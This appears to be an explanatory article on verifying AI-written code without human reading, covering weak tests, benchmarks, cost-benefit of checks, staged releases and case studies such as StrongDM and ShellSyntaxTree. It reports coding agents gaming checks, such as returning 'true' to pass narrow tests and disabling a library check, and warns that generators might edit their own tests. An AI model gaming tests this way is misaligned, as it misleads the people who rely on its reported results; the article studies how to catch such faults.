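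Automated checks can do most of the searching for faults that appear only in cases nobody tried. In one Django task, agents had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 changes passed although they would fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the changes that their new tests rejected, and attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Tests aimed at lines that had not been run raised the number of tasks with a newly exposed fault only from 190 to 198, while planting faults and writing tests to catch them raised it to 251.

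Half of the 22 wrong changes that Wang and colleagues identified solved the stated problem but broke something else. For instance, one mode of a maths library rejected ordinary points because it misclassified their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The agent switched off the check in that mode, so the library also accepted points with coordinates that really were imaginary. Running all the developers' tests would have caught 11 of the 22 wrong changes. Finding the rest requires new tests, such as comparing the old and new programs on inputs that the change shouldn't affect.

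Maintainability is the hardest of the seven to test, because code that is hard to maintain may still work correctly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task that asked for one function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output was the same as if every line had used the function. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there. A linter rule against direct printing would catch this, but someone has to think of the rule. In FrontierCode, each project's maintainers write such criteria, and a language model applies those that ordinary code can't check.

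Chong and colleagues looked for security faults with a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. It reported 159 problems in GPT-4o's code and 61 in the human authors' code. Of GPT-4o's problems, 71 would stop the code from compiling, so nobody would have approved them by accident, which leaves 88 to compare with the humans' 61. Most of the 88 were unsafe casts, which can make a program read or write the wrong part of memory. A test with ordinary inputs may never trigger such a fault. However, an analyser can't detect that a program wrongly shows one table's diners another table's bill, because it has no information about who should see which bill.

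The evidence on performance is weaker. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studied about 33,000 pull requests by agents and found that they did worst on performance and bug-fixing tasks. But it measured success by whether projects merged the changes, and some went unmerged only because reviewers abandoned them. Still, slow code can pass tests that use only small inputs. For example, a bill splitter that tried every way of handing out the leftover cents would pass tests with three diners but could run for hours with 40.

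A wrong test is easiest to find before an agent starts work. FrontierCode's task authors write a valid solution that differs from their own and check that the tests accept it. They also write a deliberately lazy solution and check that the tests reject it. The benchmark also lets a model adapt some tests to the names an agent chose. This would have avoided the `get_annotation` problem, but a team approving unread code should log and review such edits like any other change to a check.

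### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The gap can narrow because models make fewer mistakes or because tests catch more of them, and a benchmark score doesn't show which. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models have clearly improved, but some of those passes probably came from weak tests, or from models guessing or remembering details that the task descriptions left out.

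METR's maintainers also accepted more of the changes written by newer models. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected changes failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. The adjusted merge rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, which would widen the gap between them. But this difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that had led the field at their release.

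METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete 50% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model, it was 4 and 2 minutes. METR considers the difference between the two measures robust, but not the trend.

More recent results come from FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks written by open-source maintainers. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published it in June 2026. A change scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would insist on before merging. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Producing mergeable code was therefore still difficult, but the scores don't measure how many of the rejected changes would have passed ordinary tests.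 Later scores may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0, which Epoch lists separately.

A better model can make passing changes more likely to be correct, even if the tests stay the same. The top agent in Yu and colleagues' study was right 62% of the time, and 21% of its passing changes were wrong. If a newer agent were right 90% of the time and the tests still accepted 44% of wrong changes, only about 5% of its passing changes would be wrong. If its mistakes were also harder to catch, as Iyengar's results suggest, and the tests accepted 80% of them, about 8% of its passing changes would be wrong, even though its pass rate would rise from 94% to 98%.

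## Which checks are worth their cost, and when should someone still read the code?

Researchers found faults in AI-written changes that had passed their tests, and another check could have caught many of them. But every check takes work to write, run and maintain, and most reject some correct code. The table compares the four main kinds of check.

| | Tests | Types and static rules | Evals | Proofs |
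|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to write | Low for examples, moderate for properties | Low once people know the language | High, because people have to label cases | Very high by hand, lower with agents |
| Cost to run | Usually seconds or minutes, but mutation analysis takes much longer | Usually seconds | Model use for every case, plus checks of the judge | Often low to recheck, sometimes high to find |
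| Upkeep when requirements change | Revise the affected answers and properties | Revise the types and the code that uses them | Revise the criteria and regrade old cases | Revise the theorem and find a new proof |
| False rejects | From wrong, flaky or over-specific tests | Some code that would run correctly | From small samples and judges' mistakes | Correct code that nobody manages to prove |
| What a pass establishes | The inputs tried gave acceptable outputs | No run breaks the type rules, if the type system is sound | A quality rate, within a margin of error | The theorem holds for every input it covers |
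| What the approver still reads | Properties, expected answers and skipped tests | Types, signatures and escape hatches | Criteria, a sample of graded outputs and the judge's error rates | The theorem, its definitions and assumptions, and its link to the running code |

A University of Cambridge lecture ranks similar methods by cost and reliability. It recommends relying less on code review and tests, and more on types and proofs, as tools become less reliable. The lecture rates code review as cheap to implement, which is true of setting it up, but someone then has to spend time reading every change. Types stay cheap, so they are a sensible place to start, though they catch only a minority of functional bugs.

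### Comparing a check's cost with the loss it prevents

A check is worth adding if it prevents more loss than it costs. Over a year,

loss avoided = *N* × *w* × *d* × *L*

where *N* is the number of changes, *w* is the share that are wrong but pass the existing checks, *d* is the share of those that the new check would catch, and *L* is the average loss when such a change goes into use. The cost should include the time people spend on false rejects. A new check that misses the same faults as the old ones has a *d* near zero, however well it does on its own.

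Suppose the company behind the bill-splitting app maintains two components. Each gets 100 changes a year, and 10 of those changes are wrong but pass the existing tests. One component is an internal page that lists the restaurants using the app. A mistake there costs about $50, because someone notices it and asks an agent for a fix. The other component charges diners' cards, and a mistake there costs $20,000 on average in refunds, support and lost customers. The table below uses invented costs and catch rates to compare three checks.

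| Possible check | Cost per year | Share of remaining faults caught | Loss avoided, internal page | Loss avoided, payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based tests | $1,000 | 50% | $250 | $100,000 |
| A person reads every change | $10,000 | 40% | $200 | $40,000 |
| A proof about the splitting arithmetic | $8,000 | 10% | $50 | $6,000 |

None of the checks is worth adding for the internal page. For payments, the tests leave five wrong changes a year and reading the code leaves three, and both save much more than they cost. The proof would then prevent only 0.3 wrong changes a year, because few of the remaining faults are in the arithmetic. The proof would be worth adding if an agent could write and maintain it for $2,000, and the proof projects of 2026 suggest these costs are falling.

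Nobody knows *L* exactly, but a team can work out the loss at which each check breaks even. The tests are worth adding if an average mistake costs more than $200, and reading the code after the tests is worth adding if an average mistake costs more than $5,000. The team then only has to judge whether an average mistake in a given component would cost more or less than those amounts.

An average can hide a rare disaster. Ninety-nine losses of $200 and one of nearly $2 million also average $20,000. A company that couldn't survive the large loss should spend more on preventing it than the average suggests.

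*I still care about the code* (2025), an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives a less formal version of the rule, based on the impact of a mistake, its probability and the chance of detecting it. It also asks developers to imagine being on call for the application and consider when they would be comfortable releasing a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines.

### Limiting the harm from a false accept

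A team can also reduce *L* by making mistakes easier to undo. In a *staged release*, a small share of users get the change first, and the team watches for problems before giving it to everyone. A *rollback* returns the software to its previous version. Meta monitors its staged releases and can roll changes back quickly, according to Adams and colleagues. RADAR, Meta's system for approving low-risk changes, also sets daily limits on some automated sources and can pause automation for a use that causes an incident.

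Suppose the app handles 100,000 bills a day and a fault miscalculates one bill in 100. A full release would produce about 1,000 wrong bills on the first day, but a release to 1% of users would produce about 10. If the team notices those and rolls back, it avoids most of the harm. A fault that affects one bill in a million would almost certainly not appear among the 1,000 bills in the first stage, so a staged release protects mainly against common faults.

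*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that relied heavily on fixing mistakes quickly. Its agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months, human review was optional, and few checks could block a change. Lopopolo explains that the team could fix mistakes easily but lost a lot by waiting. The product was an internal trial version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, so this reasoning might not apply to software that charges payment cards.

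Rollback does little when the harm is immediate. It restores the old code, but it can't recall a leaked card number or a payment already sent, or restore deleted data without a backup. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) describes a fault in Amazon's DynamoDB database service in October 2025. Two automated operations interfered with each other and erased the address that programs used to reach the service in one region. The disruption spread through Amazon's cloud. AI had not written the faulty code. Faults like this depend on timing, so they can stay hidden through every stage of a release and then do widespread damage at once.

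A rollback can't limit harm that nobody notices. If the app showed diners' names to the wrong restaurant, its error and crash counts would look normal. Monitoring, like testing, needs an oracle to tell correct behavior from incorrect. The app can confirm that each set of shares adds up to the bill before charging anyone, but there may be no equally simple check for a privacy mistake. Silent faults can also leave wrong records, which fixing the code doesn't correct. The most thorough checks before release should therefore go to changes that could cause irreversible or hard-to-notice harm.

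### Three projects that don't rely on reading

Automatic approval is becoming an ordinary product feature. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub's AI assistant can now approve changes as well as review them. *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (InfoQ, 2026) describes an open-source system, modelled on RADAR, that lets an AI reviewer approve changes by the maintainers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The language-learning company Duolingo uses a bot to assess the risk of each change. *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (Deitke, 2026) reports that the company's time to merge fell from 18 hours to 12 without an increase in defects.

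StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to computer systems, went further. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, reports that the rules of its three-person AI team, formed in July 2025, forbid people to write or review code. Ordinary tests were not enough, because agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, which can pass a narrow test without doing the task. The team switched to *scenarios*, which describe a user's whole task, and often kept them outside the project's code as held-out tests.

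Agents also built working copies of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, so that the scenarios could run thousands of times an hour. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The developer who created the copies also aimed to make them fully compatible with popular client libraries for those services. This gave the team a partly independent check on the copies, but a copy, like any mock, can still differ from the real service.

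A language model judges whether each run would probably satisfy the user, and the team measures the share that pass. That share means little without the model's error rates, and McCarthy gives neither the share nor the error rates. It is also unclear who wrote the scenarios. A screenshot caption mentions "synthetic scenario curation", which suggests that models drafted some of them and people chose which to keep.

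By October, the team had working demonstrations, and it later released a program of about 32,000 lines. The team has not published defect counts, security incidents or a comparison with reviewed code. Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*), but the sale is hardly evidence of the unread code's quality. The method may also be expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

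Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes a narrower project, ShellSyntaxTree, which splits typed commands into parts so that an AI assistant, Netclaw, can recognise commands its user has already approved. If ShellSyntaxTree returned only the first half of `git pull && rm -r photos`, Netclaw might delete the photos without asking.

Stannard tests the parser on thousands of commands that agents ran, each paired with an expected result. The commands come from Netclaw's logs, with sensitive details removed. For PowerShell, one of the two command languages, the project used made-up commands based on similar tasks. Every change has to pass all the tests, which run in less than a minute. Stannard writes the specifications and looks for examples and counterexamples, while agents write the parser. He doesn't say who worked out all the expected results.

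The parser is also easier to check because it only identifies a command's parts and doesn't decide whether the command is safe. If a command is too complicated to analyse, the parser reports this, and Netclaw can ask the user. This replaces some possible false accepts with extra questions.

The parser has been in use for months, and Netclaw has thousands of active installations. Stannard acknowledges regressions and says a day or two of work is enough to analyse them, but he doesn't say how many commands Netclaw wrongly approved. The logs may contain few commands designed to deceive the parser, and these matter most for a security decision. He calls his method verification because it tries to be exhaustive, but a few thousand commands are still a sample. He considers the project a rare exception and thinks people should read most AI-written code.

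The third case is an experiment by Lavigne (2026), described in *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code*, to learn what it would take to use unread AI code in production. According to *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026), an agent wrote FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". The agent had to revise the program until it satisfied constraints fixed in advance, apparently by Lavigne. These included property-based tests, mutation testing and a check for side effects such as writing files.

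Mutation testing helped check the program as well as the tests. If the agent had added an unnecessary line, a mutant without that line would still pass the tests, which would draw attention to the line.

Lavigne concluded that he must always verify AI-written code but need not always read it. He also found setting up the checks currently takes more work than reading the code, which is unsurprising for such a short program. The experiment doesn't show how many faults the checks would miss, or whether they would work on a larger program. The checks might be worth setting up if agents rewrote the same function many times, because the team could reuse them for each rewrite.

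### Who will understand the code, and who will answer for it?

Even if the checks catch every fault, people who stop reading code will understand less of the system. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who work without AI have to understand unfamiliar code before they can usefully change it, but with an agent they can skip that step. Osmani asks how an engineer will fix a failure at 2 a.m. if even the person who submitted the code can't explain it.

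Surveys suggest the concern is widespread. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes another survey, which found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. The company that commissioned it sells AI debugging tools, so it had an interest in that result.

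One argument against reading generated code is that almost nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces. *I still care about the code* rejects the comparison because a language model's output, unlike a compiler's, is unpredictable. A team can tolerate that unpredictability if it checks every output, but a passed check won't help anyone diagnose a failure that the check missed.

Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, replies that the tool that made a bug can also fix it. He no longer reads the code, but he writes the requirements and tries out the finished program. He admits that review used to teach people the codebase and says teams must now find another way to learn it. Lopopolo's account also gives some reason for caution about leaving maintenance to agents. OpenAI's agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they automated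 much of the work. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

A team can check whether it has lost too much understanding of its system by planting a fault in a copy and asking the person on call to find it without the agent that wrote the code. If nobody can, the team should assign people to read the parts they would need to repair in an emergency.

The other common objection concerns accountability. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) asks whether the engineers, the AI provider or the company that sold the product would be liable if a subtle error in StrongDM's unread code let the wrong person into a system. Customers have no accepted standard for judging such software, and vendors still use the disclaimers they used when people wrote and reviewed every line. The article suggests warranties based on what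 the vendor tested, but reports finding no vendor that offered one.

Osmani says a person must take responsibility for a change however much AI contributed. This settles who is accountable for the change inside the company, but not who compensates a customer. It also means little if that person approves hundreds of changes a day and lacks the time or authority to refuse one. In the LeadDev survey, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

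### A record of why someone approved the code

Safety engineers explain why they consider a system acceptable in an *assurance case*, a written argument that divides a claim into parts and gives evidence for each. A sign-off record can use the same form. Osmani recommends a shorter note with the purpose of a change, proof that it works, its risk, AI's role in the change, and where a reviewer should look. A record for unread code should also state how independent the evidence is, what it doesn't cover, and what would justify withdrawing the approval.

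For the Python bill splitter, the main claim might be "For bills up to $1,000 and one to eight payers, `split` follows the sum and closeness rules, and the app can safely use it to charge diners." The record would also include the approver's name and the fact that the code passed on the agent's second attempt. The rest might look like this, with invented results.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Independence | Known gaps |
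|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are what customers want | The product manager judged 12 example bills | High: a person judged them before any code existed | The rules don't say who pays an extra cent, so the same person may pay it every week |
| The shares follow the rules | 100,000 generated bills without a failure, and all four non-equivalent mutants detected | High: another model wrote the tests from the specification, and the generator can't edit them | Real bills may differ from the generated ones |
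| The change affects no other code | One changed file, no new imports and no suppressed warnings | High: the generator doesn't control these rules | The rules don't limit running time |
| The app sends valid weights | One end-to-end scenario passes | Low: the generator wrote it in the same session as the code | Nobody has tried entering only zeros |
| The harm from a mistake is limited | The app refuses shares that don't add up to the bill, the release starts with 1% of restaurants, and the team has rehearsed a rollback | Medium: a person tested the refusal, but an agent wrote it | A rollback won't refund diners, and shares can add up but still be unfair |

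Approval would lapse if:

- a real bill broke either rule;
- anyone changed the function, its specification or the tests;
- the app began to accept larger bills or groups; or
- the team discovered that the generator could have edited the tests.

The fourth row of the table is a good reason to delay approval. A few zeros on the payment screen could cause a division by zero, and the only evidence against this comes from the generator. The 100,000 clean runs in the second row provide no evidence about it, so an independent test of that screen would add more confidence than another million generated bills.

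The record is longer than the ten-line function, so reading the code would be quicker here. A record is more useful for a long program, or for one that agents often rewrite, because the specification and tests can stay the same while a tool updates the results. A team can also write one record for a class of low-risk changes. The results should come from the system that ran the checks, not from the agent's summary, and a person should write the claim and the known gaps.

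### What someone should still read

Someone should read the specification and the checks, especially any checks that have changed. *I still care about the code* treats the test code as the minimum to stay on top of. Martin instead uses automated checks on the tests, then tries the program himself. That may be enough for a program he can try thoroughly, but a person using an app is unlikely to notice that a test for a rare case has the wrong expected answer. A reasonable compromise is to read the properties and expected answers and skip the code that sets up each test.

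Reading a test may not reveal that it can never fail. *ai generated tests as ceremony* (2026) suggests temporarily breaking the program to see whether the test fails. RADAR is stricter about changes in test infrastructure. It blocks some automated sources with "test" in their names so that people review their changes.

Someone should also read code at a *trust boundary*, where a program receives data it can't trust or grants access to something valuable. If a change affects logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, Osmani wants a person to consider how an attacker might exploit it and a security tool to check it. In the bill-splitting app, trust-boundary code would include the function that converts typed amounts to cents and the code that charges a card. For changes written by people, RADAR excludes some areas from automatic review, including code covered by US financial reporting law.

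Finally, someone should read a random sample of the changes the verifier accepted. Suppose a team accepts 1,000 changes, examines 200 of them thoroughly and finds that six are wrong. The error rate in the sample is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%, so about 30 of the 1,000 are probably wrong.

The false-accept rate differs from the 3% because it also depends on how many wrong changes the verifier rejected. If the verifier accepted 30 wrong changes and rejected 270, counting every failed attempt, its false-accept rate is about 30/300, or 10%.

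A program should choose the sample of changes to audit after approval, so that nobody can take more care over those changes. The team can read a larger share of risky changes if it weights each group's results by the group's size when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose it reads 50 of 900 low-risk changes and finds one wrong, and 50 of 100 high-risk changes and finds four wrong. The estimate is 18 wrong low-risk changes and eight wrong high-risk ones, or 2.6% of the total. Dividing the five wrong changes by the 100 read would give 5%.

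Auditors miss faults too. The team can estimate how many by adding known faults to copies of some of the changes the auditors examine. If the auditors catch eight out of ten of these, the first example probably had seven or eight wrong changes rather than the six they found, and the share of accepted changes that are wrong is closer to 4% than 3%.
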